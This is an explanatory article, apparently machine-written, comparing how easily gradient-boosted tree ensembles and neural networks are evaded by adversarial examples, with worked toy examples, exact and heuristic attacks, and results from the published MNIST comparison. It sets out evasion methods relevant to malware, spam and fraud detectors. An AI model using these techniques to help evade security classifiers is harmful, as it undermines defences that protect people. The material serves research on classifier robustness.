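# Are gradient-boosted trees harder to evade than neural networks?

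## What are boosted trees, and what does it mean to evade a classifier?

Gradient-boosted trees are a machine-learning method that predicts a number or a category by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Friedman (2001) introduced the method in *Greedy function approximation*, and most people now use it through software packages such as XGBoost and LightGBM. It is best suited to tabular data, meaning records with a fixed set of columns, such as card payments or summaries of program files. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 kinds of model on 51 tabular datasets and found that boosted trees are still strong contenders, though the best neural networks now equal or beat them once tuned and combined. Boosted trees remain common in security. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, describe tree ensembles as widely deployed in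 production cybersecurity systems. All 14 baseline classifiers that Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released with their malware benchmark, *EMBER2024*, are LightGBM models. Researchers also still apply boosted trees to fraud, as in *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025).

In uses like these, somebody gains from a wrong answer. Evasion means changing an input at prediction time so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to cause such an error. Neural networks are notoriously easy to evade. Whether boosted trees are harder to evade depends on how each model turns an input into a label and on how we measure the size of a change.

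### From one tree to a sum of trees

An input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each feature, such as a column of a table or a pixel of an image. A decision tree sorts inputs by a chain of comparisons. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed number, the threshold, and sends the input down one of two branches depending on the result. The chain ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that training software builds a tree greedily from the root down, picking the feature and threshold that score best at each node without revising earlier choices.

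The smallest useful tree is a stump, which has one threshold and two leaves. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) writes it as f(x) = w_l + w_r · 1[xᵢ ≥ b]. The term 1[xᵢ ≥ b] is 1 when the feature xᵢ is at least the threshold b and 0 otherwise, so the stump outputs w_l below b and w_l + w_r at or above it.

An ensemble adds such functions together. With T trees the score is F(x) = f₁(x) + … + f_T(x), and in a problem with two classes, −1 and +1, the sign of the score gives the label. Here is a toy ensemble of three stumps on two features:

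| Stump | Comparison | Output if it holds | Output if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ ≥ 0.50 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | x₁ ≥ 0.49 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | x₂ ≥ 0.33 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

At the point x = (0.48, 0.30), all three comparisons fail, so the score is −0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −1.3 and the label is −1. The three thresholds divide the plane into six rectangles, and the score is constant within each one.

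Boosting builds the sum one tree at a time, fitting each new tree to correct the errors of those before it. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes a version that first computes, for each training example, a first derivative g and a second derivative h of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the current prediction is. These derivatives describe how the loss would respond to a small change in that prediction. The new tree then groups the examples into leaves, and each leaf receives the output −G / (H + λ), where G and H are the sums of g and h over the examples in the leaf and λ is a constant that damps large values.

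If the loss is ½(y − ŷ)², where y is the true value and ŷ the current prediction, then g = ŷ − y and h = 1, so a leaf's output is close to the average of what the earlier trees left unexplained. For example, if a leaf holds four examples whose true values exceed their predictions by 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and λ = 1, its output is 2.0 / 5 = 0.4. The software usually shrinks this output further by multiplying it by a learning rate, so that later trees can contribute. Rajhans and Khawarev, for example, trained XGBoost models of 100 or 200 trees, at most five or six levels deep, with a learning rate of 0.05.

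The "gradient" in gradient boosting is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's prediction, and the software uses it during training. An attacker of a trained model instead wants the derivative with respect to the input.

A random forest also combines many trees, but the software trains them separately, so no tree corrects another's errors. The software trains each tree on its own random sample of the data and chooses each split from a random selection of features. The forest then averages the trees' outputs or takes a vote. Because an average of trees is still a sum of step functions, the methods for analysing boosted trees also apply to forests.

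### The models on the other side of the comparison

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant, which gives the score w·x + b. Logistic regression is a linear model whose score passes through an S-shaped curve to become a probability.

A basic support vector machine is also a linear classifier, trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Many versions replace the linear score with a weighted sum of similarities between the input and certain training examples, so the boundary can curve. With the popular radial basis function (RBF), similarity decreases smoothly with distance.

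A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. In all three families, as usually built, the score's slope is quick to compute and a small change in the input produces a small change in the score, whereas a tree's score stays flat and then jumps as the input changes.

### Evasion as a minimisation problem

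Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, put the attacker's task in one line. Let c be the classifier, x the original input and d a measure of distance. Then the attacker must

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x) ≠ c(x′).

The attacker wants the input x′ that is nearest to x among those that receive a different label. The change from x to x′ is the minimal perturbation.

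The distance d represents the attacker's effort. A spammer, for instance, wants small, easy edits that get a message past the filter. Kantchelian and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the model, to measure the weakness of the model itself rather than how well it can be kept secret. They also let the attacker alter the features directly. Real attackers have less freedom, since a modified program must still run and network traffic must still obey its protocol, so a small minimal perturbation does not by itself show that a practical attack exists.

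Papers in this field often use four measures of distance. The table lists each measure, the kind of change it favours, and the size of two example edits under that measure. Both edits are to an image of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The first changes one pixel by 0.40, and the second changes every pixel by 0.01.

| Measure | Definition | Change it favours | One pixel by 0.40 | All pixels by 0.01 |
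|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features altered | Very few features, by any amount | 1 | 784 |
| L1 | Sum of absolute changes | Few features, by limited amounts | 0.40 | 7.84 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | Small changes, less concentrated | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | Tiny changes spread over all features | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The single-pixel edit is the smaller of the two under L0 and L1 but the larger under L2 and L-infinity. A model can therefore be fragile under one measure and fairly robust under another, so a claim that it is hard to evade should specify the measure. When all features are yes-or-no, any change to a feature has size 1, so L-infinity is 1 for every edit and the other three measures rank edits in the same order.

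### Exact attacks, heuristic attacks and certificates

Finding the smallest perturbation that fools a model often takes a lot of computation, so researchers frequently use a heuristic attack, which searches for any adversarial example. If the attack finds one with a perturbation of size 0.2, then 0.2 is an upper bound on the minimum. If it finds none, that doesn't prove none exists, because a better search might have succeeded.

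A certificate, by contrast, proves that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label, so it gives a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that does. For the toy ensemble, we can find one by inspection. At x = (0.48, 0.30), the nearest threshold on x₁ is 0.49, which is 0.01 away, and the only threshold on x₂ is 0.03 away. If both features move by less than 0.01, every comparison gives the same result and the score remains −1.3. This certifies the label for every L-infinity perturbation below 0.01, but not for larger ones.

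An exact attack closes the gap. It returns the minimal perturbation together with a proof that none is smaller.

A model's robust error at perturbation size ε is the share of test inputs that it already misclassifies or that an attacker can make it misclassify with a change no larger than ε. Andriushchenko and Hein note that heuristic attacks give lower bounds on robust error and certificates give upper bounds. Suppose that a model gets 20 of 1,000 test inputs wrong, that a heuristic attack breaks another 300, and that certificates prove 500 robust. The robust error is then between 32% and 50%, with 180 inputs undecided. This gap matters when comparing different kinds of models, because if a heuristic attack breaks fewer inputs on model A than on model B, model A may be more robust or the attack may suit it badly.

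The exact problem is hard in theory for tree ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input makes an ensemble output a positive score is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. They still solve the exact problem for real models by writing it as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such a program can also produce certificates. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, searches a box of allowed changes around a malicious network flow and certifies the flow if the solver proves that no point in the box escapes detection.

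Robustness is much easier to check for stumps because each one depends on a single feature, so under L-infinity one can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results. Andriushchenko and Hein use this to decide exactly whether a perturbation of size ε can change the label, in O(T log T) time for T stumps. For deeper trees, they take the most damaging leaf that a perturbed input could reach in each tree and add up the outputs. If the total still has the right sign, the input is certified as safe. This test can reject a safe input, since the most damaging leaves of two trees may require incompatible changes to the same feature.

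### Why attacks on networks follow the gradient

Exact methods for neural networks also exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons, so most evaluations of networks rely on heuristic attacks. The standard attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is a list of n slopes showing how fast the loss rises as each feature increases.

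Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method. It adds to the input the perturbation

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. Every feature moves by the same amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss.

A linear model shows why this is so effective. With weights w, a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If each feature moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of features. For a given ε and m, the change in score grows with n. With 784 pixels and m = 0.1, changing each pixel by a hundredth of its range (ε = 0.01) moves the score by 0.784.

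For logistic regression, the method is exact under L-infinity. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the method to work on them too, and at the same ε a network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Projected gradient descent, a stronger version, takes many small steps and after each one brings the total change back within the permitted size.

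None of this applies directly to trees. The toy ensemble's score is constant inside each rectangle, so every slope there is zero. The score jumps at a threshold, so no slope exists there. Because the thresholds occupy no area, mathematicians say that the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

At x = (0.48, 0.30), shifting either feature by 0.001 changes none of the three comparisons, so the score stays at −1.3 and both slopes of F are zero. The loss depends on the input only through F, so its gradient is also zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the fast gradient sign method returns the input unchanged for any ε. An attacker who cannot compute slopes might estimate them by nudging each feature and watching the output, but Rajhans and Khawarev point out that on XGBoost models these estimates are close to zero within a leaf, which makes the direction of the attack essentially random.

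The toy ensemble gives a reason to be cautious about concluding from properties like these that trees are more robust than networks. Chen and colleagues remark that people might draw that conclusion. The ensemble's score is −1.3 and its gradient is zero at both (0.10, 0.10) and (0.48, 0.30), but the nearest threshold is 0.23 away from the first point and only 0.01 away from the second.

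## Why does a missing gradient not stop an attacker?

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) suggested that the robustness of decision trees "could simply stem from their non-differentiability", which is close to the belief that trees resist attack because they have no gradient. They had trained five trees, each on a separate set of 10,000 handwritten digits, and counted how often an adversarial example made for one tree also fooled another. This happened less often than with neural networks or logistic regression. They suggested the same explanation for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example.

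That remark concerns only adversarial examples that transfer between separately trained trees, and the same paper gives a method for fooling a single tree directly. Chen and colleagues mention the broader belief that trees are more robust than networks, but only to reject it, and they name nobody who holds it.

The belief that a missing gradient stops an attacker combines the claim that adversarial examples for trees are hard to find with the claim that none lie nearby. A missing gradient clearly matters to the first claim, since the standard attacks on networks follow the gradient. The second claim depends on where in the input space the label changes, and a slope of zero at the input gives no information about that. If adversarial examples lay close to ordinary inputs but every gradient-based attack failed to find them, a defender who had tried only those attacks would see the same test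 results as if the model were robust.

### Evading the toy ensemble

The toy ensemble has only six cells of constant score. An attacker who has the model can compute all six scores, find the point in each cell nearest to the original input, and choose the closest of these points with a different label.

Finding the nearest point in a cell is easy because each feature can be handled separately. A feature value already in the cell's range stays the same, and any other value moves to the nearer edge of the range. The table shows the result for x = (0.48, 0.30), which has the label −1.

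| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Nearest point | Score | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.49 | below 0.33 | (0.48, 0.30) | −1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 to 0.50 | below 0.33 | (0.49, 0.30) | −0.7 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 and above | below 0.33 | (0.50, 0.30) | +0.5 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| below 0.49 | 0.33 and above | (0.48, 0.33) | −0.4 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.33 and above | (0.49, 0.33) | +0.2 | 0.03 | 0.032 |
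| 0.50 and above | 0.33 and above | (0.50, 0.33) | +1.4 | 0.03 | 0.036 |

Raising x₁ by 0.01 lifts the score to −0.7, which leaves the label unchanged. Raising it by 0.02 lifts the score to +0.5 and flips the label. The other two cells with positive scores are farther away, so the minimal perturbation is 0.02. The attack is exact because it searched every cell, and it used no gradient. The earlier certificate was conservative, since it covered perturbations only up to 0.01 although the label doesn't change until 0.02.

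For an attacker who can read the model, the thresholds are more useful than a gradient. A gradient describes how the score changes near the input, whereas the thresholds mark every place where the score can change. But the thresholds in a real ensemble create too many cells to check one by one. Just one threshold on each of 784 pixels produces 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Practical attacks differ mainly in how they avoid checking every cell.

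### Attacks that read the trees

A single tree has few cells, one for each leaf. Papernot and colleagues start from the leaf that the input reaches, climb to its parent, and look down the other branch for a leaf with a different label. If they find none, they climb another level and look again. They then change the input's features to satisfy the comparisons on the path to the new leaf.

This takes very little computation, but two leaves that are close in the tree can be far apart in the input space. The comparison that separates neighbouring leaves may have a threshold far from the feature's current value, while a threshold at the top of the tree may be only 0.001 away. The method doesn't minimise the change, so the change can be much larger than necessary. For ordinary single trees trained on a small diabetes dataset, Chen and colleagues measured an average L-infinity perturbation of 0.206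 with this method, against a true minimum of 0.060.

The method also does not extend to ensembles. Each leaf adds a number to a sum instead of assigning a label, and a change that moves the input to a new leaf in one tree may also move it in others.

The exact solver of Kantchelian and colleagues handles the whole ensemble at once. It represents every comparison in the model as a yes-or-no variable and adds rules that exclude impossible combinations. The toy ensemble has three comparisons and so eight combinations of answers. Two of these are impossible because they put x₁ at or above 0.50 but below 0.49, which leaves the six cells. Further rules make each tree use exactly one leaf, consistent with the answers, and require the sum of the leaf outputs to have the opposite sign from the sum for the original input. The solver then minimises the distance from the original input.

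The solver saves work by discarding many cells together. Suppose it has already found the adversarial example at distance 0.02 in the toy ensemble. Any point with x₂ at or above 0.33 is at least 0.03 away, so the solver can drop all three cells in that region without computing their scores. This technique, called branch and bound, lets the solver prove that an answer is the best possible without examining every cell. The attacker can also add rules about valid inputs, for example that exactly one of several yes-or-no features must be on.

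The solver can be slow, and its running time varies enormously between models. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, timed it on ordinary boosted trees under L-infinity, using 20 processor threads. It took an average of 0.013 seconds per input on a small breast-cancer dataset, 375 seconds on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and 52 minutes on HIGGS, a physics dataset with 10.5 million training examples.

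Kantchelian and colleagues also built a faster attack that doesn't prove its change is the smallest possible. At each step it considers every possible change to a single feature and makes the one that pushes the score furthest towards the other label, repeating until the label flips. From the toy input, raising x₂ to 0.33 gives a score of −0.4, while raising x₁ to 0.50 gives +0.5. The attack therefore raises x₁, which flips the label in one step.

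This is a form of finite differences, in which the attacker compares the score before and after a change of definite size. Rajhans and Khawarev observed that estimated slopes are close to zero inside a leaf, but that applies to nudges too small to cross a threshold. Here the attacker chooses changes that cross thresholds, so the differences are informative.

In an ensemble of 1,000 trees with 15 comparisons each, testing every single-feature change separately could take 15 million tree evaluations per step, because there are up to 15,000 changes to test on each tree. Kantchelian and colleagues instead pass through each tree once, tracking which leaves the input could reach if only one feature changed and skipping any branch that would require changing a second. The running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the model. This was fast enough for them to generate more than 11 million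 altered inputs while training a single model.

The greedy attack is designed to alter few features and does not account for how far each one moves. It can also miss the best solution, because two changes that achieve little separately may flip the label together.

### Attacks that see only the label

The methods above need a copy of the model. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) assume only that the attacker can submit inputs and see the resulting labels, without access to scores, thresholds or leaf values. An attacker could train a substitute model and attack that instead, but Cheng and colleagues attack the target itself by changing what they measure.

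An attacker can choose a direction θ from the original input x and define g(θ) as the distance in that direction at which the label changes. To compute g(θ), the attacker steps outwards until the label flips, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the flip. The label changes abruptly, but a small change in direction usually changes the distance only slightly, so g has useful slopes even when the model has none.

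The toy ensemble has only two features, so an angle can describe a direction. At 0° the attacker raises only x₁, and at 90° only x₂. The distances from (0.48, 0.30) are as follows.

| Angle | 0° | 30° | 56.3° | 71.6° | 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the label change | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.058 |

At angles between 0° and 56.3°, the path meets the line x₁ = 0.50 at a distance of 0.02 / cos(angle), which varies smoothly. An attacker at 30° who tries slightly smaller angles sees the distance fall and can keep reducing the angle to reach the true minimum at 0°.

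With hundreds of features, trying every direction is impossible, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the slope of g from random turns:

ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β · u,

where u is a random vector and β is a small number, 0.005 in their experiments. If turning towards u shortens the distance, the attack moves θ that way, and if it lengthens the distance, the attack moves θ the opposite way. Because a single estimate is noisy, they average 20 of them at each step.

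They tested this on boosted trees trained with LightGBM. On MNIST, where the model was 98.09% accurate, the attack found adversarial examples at an average L2 distance of 0.61 after about 5,000 queries (requests for a label) and 0.55 after about 32,000. When they ran the same attack on a convolutional neural network for MNIST, the average was still 1.05 after about 52,000 queries. These distances are upper bounds from a heuristic attack, so they don't establish which model is more robust. But the attack didn't use either model's gradient, and lacking one gave the trees no visible protection.

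This approach can miss the smallest perturbation, even in the toy example. The distance has a second low point at 71.6°, where the path reaches the corner at (0.49, 0.33). An attacker who starts at 75° and accepts only small improvements will stop there, with a perturbation of 0.032 instead of 0.020. Larger ensembles have many more corners. On boosted trees trained to separate the digits 2 and 6, Chen and colleagues found that the attack's average L-infinity perturbation was 0.168, while the exact solver's was 0.064. On several smaller datasets, the two were much closer. Cheng and colleagues' main convergence proof also assumes a smooth boundary, which trees do not have.

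Researchers continue to develop attacks that need only the model's labels. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for records that mix numbers with categories. The attack ranks features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and alters the influential ones until the label flips. A binary search between the original and altered records then finds a point close to the decision boundary. Finally, the attack moves features back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each move only if the label stays wrong.

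Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90% across several kinds of model. Their method guarantees only that no further single move of this sort would help, under a distance that gives more weight to changes in influential features. Its perturbations are therefore not directly comparable with minimal ones under L2 or L-infinity. Its main advantage over the earlier label-only search is that it keeps every record valid, for instance by replacing a category only with another permitted category.

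### Walking from leaf to leaf

Zhang and colleagues return to the attacker who has the model, and use knowledge of the trees to guide a fast heuristic search. They start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move step by step towards the original. They describe each position by the leaves the input reaches, one in each tree. At each step they consider the combinations that differ in a single leaf, discard those that no input can reach or that restore the correct label, and move to the remaining combination whose inputs come closest to the original.

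In the toy ensemble, suppose the walk starts in the upper right cell, where all three comparisons hold. The point in that cell nearest the original is (0.50, 0.33). Changing the third stump's leaf moves x₂ back to 0.30 and keeps the score positive at +0.5, which gives the minimal perturbation of 0.02 in one step. If the walk starts in the narrow cell with a score of +0.2, it gets stuck, because changing the first leaf moves it farther from the original under L2 and changing either of the others restores the correct label. It would have to change two leaves at once to reach the minimum. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by running the search from 20 random starting points and keeping the best result.

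Changing a leaf can alter several features at once, so the walk is more flexible than one that changes a single feature at a time. On MNIST, the single-feature walk stopped at an average L2 distance of 0.229, and the leaf walk at 0.108.

Each step also takes little computation. The attack checks only trees with a threshold that keeps the current point from moving closer to the original, because the other trees can't lead to an improvement. On one MNIST model with 400 trees, each step examined about 368 neighbouring cells and took about as much computation as running the model once. The attack stopped after about 159 steps.

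The next table compares four L-infinity attacks on ordinary boosted trees for MNIST, with 200 trees for each of the ten digits. Cube, by Andriushchenko and Hein, is a random search that pushes a few features at a time to the edge of the permitted range and keeps the changes that bring the score closer to an error. SignOPT, by Cheng and others (2020), is a label-only attack. Times are averages over 500 images, except the solver's, which is an average over 50 because the solver is so slow.

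| Attack | What the attacker uses | Average perturbation relative to the minimum | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | Full model | 1 | 375 s |
| Leaf walk | Full model | 2.07 | 0.24 s |
| Cube | Scores | 4 | 4.4 s |
| SignOPT | Labels | 13.93 | 3.7 s |

MNIST was one of the harder cases for the leaf walk. On six of the nine datasets, the leaf walk's average perturbation was within 25% of the minimum. On HIGGS it matched the minimum to the precision reported, and it took 0.036 seconds per input, compared with 52 minutes for the solver.

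### Does computational hardness protect the model?

Another, more theoretical argument for the first claim is based on Kantchelian and colleagues' NP-completeness proof. If even finding an input with a positive score is intractable in general, one might expect large ensembles to be safe in practice.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an ensemble. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and solving it means finding truth values that satisfy every clause. Each variable becomes a feature, with a value above 0.5 meaning true. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs +1 if the clause holds and −m if it fails, where m is the number of clauses.

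If every clause holds, the score is m. If any clause fails, the score is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. A positive score is therefore possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that quickly answered the question for every ensemble would also quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows a method that can.

The result is about the worst case: no fast method works for every ensemble unless one also exists for 3-SAT, but this doesn't establish how hard any particular ensemble is. The ensembles in the proof encode arbitrary 3-SAT formulas, and a single failed clause outweighs all the satisfied ones. Training builds trees to separate examples in data, and nothing in that process makes evasion hard to compute. For some kinds of model it is provably easy, since fast exact methods exist for single trees and, under L-infinity, for boosted stumps.

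The proof shows that it can be hard to decide whether any input with the other label exists, but an attacker facing a real classifier can usually find one by picking a genuine example of the other class. A fraudster who wants a payment approved can start from a legitimate payment. Finding the nearest such input can still be hard in the worst case, but a perturbation twice the minimum size is often good enough, and the leaf walk found perturbations of about that size or smaller on all nine datasets.

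Hardness is a greater obstacle for the defender than for the attacker. An attacker needs to find only one cell with the wrong label, while a defender who wants a certificate must rule out every such cell within range. When a solver runs out of time, the defender has no proof of safety, but the attacker may already have an adversarial example.

Exact solvers can find the smallest change to an input that evades a boosted model, but whether they finish depends on the particular model and the computing time available. Kantchelian and colleagues solved the problem for an ordinary boosted model of 1,000 trees, each four levels deep, and found that very small changes were enough. Chen and colleagues ran out of time with the same method on HIGGS and on webspam, a dataset for detecting spam web pages. A year later, Zhang and colleagues ran it to completion on boosted models for both datasets, averaging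 27.5 seconds per input on webspam.

The clearest case of a solver failing involved a model that Kantchelian and colleagues had hardened by adding adversarial examples to its training data. The model had 1,000 trees, each six levels deep, and the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine. Size alone does not explain the difficulty, because Chen and colleagues obtained exact answers for a model with the same number and depth of trees that they had made robust by a different training method. Even on the hardened model, the greedy attack had already found the adversarial examples from which the solver began its search, but the solver could not determine how much closer the nearest ones might be.

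## How brittle were boosted trees in the first exact comparison?

By 2015 researchers had attacked linear models, support vector machines and neural networks, but nobody had published a comparable attack on tree ensembles. Most existing work also used L2 distance by default and rarely compared different kinds of model. Kantchelian and colleagues built their exact solver to fill this gap. They released their comparison in 2015 and published a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016. Boosted trees ranked last for robustness in the first version and shared the bottom of the ranking with random forests in the second.

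### The task and the models

The models had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, with 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images. The researchers used each image's 784 pixels directly as features and rescaled the 256 possible grey levels to run from 0 to 1.

The table lists the seven models in the 2016 version. The last column converts each error rate into a number of test images.

| Model | Description | Test error | Test images wrong |
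|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees, at most four levels deep | 0.25% | 5 |
| Random forest | Separately trained trees | 0.20% | 4 |
| Neural network | Hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 tanh units | 0.25% | 5 |
| RBF support vector machine | Weighted similarities to training images | 0.25% | 5 |
| Max-ensemble | Largest of several linear scores for each digit | 0.20% | 4 |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | Linear, with weight on few pixels | 1.5% | about 30 |
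| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | Linear, with weight on many pixels | 1.5% | about 30 |

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The max-ensemble computes several linear scores for each digit and chooses the digit with the highest score. The 2015 version had thirty linear classifiers per digit, and Kantchelian and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a shallow neural network.

The two logistic regressions differ in how training penalises large weights. One uses an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights and pushes many of them to zero. The other uses an L2 penalty, which grows with the sum of the squared weights and favours many small weights over a few large ones.

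The most accurate of the five non-linear models classifies only one more test image correctly than the least accurate, so their difference in accuracy can't explain a large difference in robustness.

For the attacks, the researchers picked 100 test images that every model classified correctly. The errors in the table add up to about 83, so this condition ruled out at most about 83 images and left more than 1,900 to choose from. For each of the 100 images, they looked for the smallest change that would flip each model's label under each of the four measures of distance.

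### Exact distances for some models, upper bounds for others

In the 2016 version, the solver found the minimal perturbation for both tree ensembles, the max-ensemble and both logistic regressions. It works on models made of steps or linear pieces, which excludes the tanh network and the RBF machine because they contain curved functions.

Kantchelian and colleagues resorted to heuristic attacks for the neural network and the RBF machine. They used projected gradient descent under L1, L2 and L-infinity. Under L0, they changed one pixel at a time and searched a grid of values at each step. The distances for these two models are therefore upper bounds, while those for the trees are exact.

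The exact attack required solving a large optimisation problem for every image. For the boosted model, the formula in the 2015 version gives a problem with at most 32,568 variables and 111,569 constraints. Each problem took between a few seconds and 30 minutes to solve.

The two versions of the comparison differ in several ways that affect how much one can conclude from them.

| Part of the comparison | 2015 version | 2016 version |
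|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Absent | Included |
| Hidden layers of the network | 40, 30 and 20 units | 60, 60 and 30 units |
| L0 attack on the network and the RBF machine | None | Heuristic |
| L2 attack on boosted trees and the max-ensemble | Best result within one hour | Exact |

So the 2015 L0 ranking compared boosted trees only with the max-ensemble and the linear models. The L2 attacks on boosted trees and the max-ensemble always reached the one-hour limit, so those distances were upper bounds too. A longer search could have made both models look more brittle, but not less. The 2016 version fixed this problem and added the missing L0 attacks.

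### Results under the four measures

Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) present the distances as box plots, which show the minimum, maximum, quartiles and median for each model and measure. White boxes show exact results and grey boxes show heuristic ones. The paper has no table of medians, so the plots give a clear ranking but few precise distances.

The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest models to evade under all four measures. The RBF machine was apparently the hardest to evade, and the network and the max-ensemble performed very similarly. The logistic regression with an L1 penalty was clearly more brittle than the one with an L2 penalty.

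In the 2015 version, the median adversarial example for boosted trees has an L0 distance (the number of changed pixels) of 8, about 1% of the image. This is well below 28 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, which the 2016 version treats as too few to turn a 2 into a 6 for a human viewer.

The max-ensemble's median was about 15 pixels, inferred from a remark in the 2015 version that a hardened tree model, with a median of 30, was about twice as robust. *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, a Berkeley thesis covering the same line of work, implies a slightly larger gap between the max-ensemble and regular trees. Its abstract describes hardened trees as five times less susceptible to evasion than regular tree ensembles and two times less susceptible than the max-ensemble, which would make the max-ensemble 2.5 times as hard to evade as regular trees. The abstract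 doesn't name the measure, but it is probably L0, because the hardened models in both versions of the paper did worse than ordinary boosted trees under the other three measures.

**L1 and L2.** Changes that the researchers called "negligible" were enough to evade the tree ensembles under these measures. Zhang and colleagues later computed exact L2 distances for the same pair of digits, which averaged 0.183 for a boosted model and 0.194 for a random forest. An L2 change of 0.183 could move one pixel by 47 grey levels or every pixel by fewer than two.

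They also tried an attack that searches only cells containing training images of the other digit. Against the boosted model, it found adversarial examples at an average L2 distance of 3.98, almost 22 times the true minimum. The nearest adversarial examples were therefore much closer to the original images than those cells were.

Trees also ranked last under the L-infinity norm, and two later exact measurements give an idea of the distances involved. Chen and colleagues found an average of 0.064 for this pair of digits, using 100 images and a boosted model with the same number of trees, depth and learning rate as the original. Zhang and colleagues found 0.065 over 500 images, using boosted models from Chen's group. Either figure corresponds to changing each pixel by at most about 17 grey levels. These are averages, whereas the original box plots mark medians, so they show the scale of the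 weakness but can't replace the missing table.

The difference between the two logistic regressions has a simple explanation. If a linear model has score s and pixel values have room to move, its minimal perturbations are:

- L1: |s| divided by the largest absolute weight
- L2: |s| divided by the Euclidean length of the weights
- L-infinity: |s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights

Suppose one model has ten weights of 0.5, another has 500 weights of 0.01, and both give an image a score of 1. Under L-infinity, both have a minimal perturbation of 0.2. Under L2 the distances are 0.63 and 4.47, and under L1 they are 2 and 100. The first model is far easier to evade under L1 and L2 because it concentrates the same total weight on fewer pixels. Kantchelian and colleagues say the L1-penalised model was more brittle because its weights were concentrated in this way.

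### How the mix of attacks affects the ranking

Setting exact attacks on one model against heuristic attacks on another makes the second model look better than it is. Let r_T be the true minimal perturbation for the trees and r_N the true one for the network. If the heuristic attack finds a perturbation k times as large as necessary, with k at least 1, the measured ratio is

k · r_N / r_T.

For example, suppose the true distances are 0.065 for the trees and 0.13 for the network, but the attack on the network stops at 0.26. The network then looks four times as robust as the trees but is only twice as robust. The trees are actually more robust than the network only if k is greater than the measured ratio.

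This bias doesn't affect the trees' distances or the 2016 comparison of trees with the max-ensemble and the logistic regressions, because the solver computed all of those distances exactly. The trees still rank last among those models on this task.

The max-ensemble is a kind of shallow network, so the trees lost to at least one network on equal terms. It isn't a typical network, though, because the researchers trained it with the convex polytope machine. According to *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, this method aims for a large margin between the classes to make evasion less effective.

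The tanh network's ranking is less certain. It appeared about as robust as the max-ensemble, which was roughly 2 to 2.5 times as hard to evade as boosted trees under L0. If the network's L0 distances were overestimated by at least that factor, it would be at least as brittle as the trees.

Heuristic attacks can be that far off. The next table uses Zhang and colleagues' L-infinity results on the digits 2 and 6 for an ordinary boosted model and one trained to resist attack. HSJA, like SignOPT, is an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. The numbers in brackets are multiples of the exact distance.

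| Attack | Ordinary model | Model trained to resist attack | Apparent gain in robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 0.065 (1) | 0.313 (1) | 4.8 times |
| Leaf walk | 0.097 (1.5) | 0.333 (1.1) | 3.4 times |
| Cube | 0.143 (2.2) | 0.337 (1.1) | 2.4 times |
| HSJA | 0.277 (4.3) | 0.470 (1.5) | 1.7 times |
| SignOPT | 0.480 (7.4) | 0.588 (1.9) | 1.2 times |

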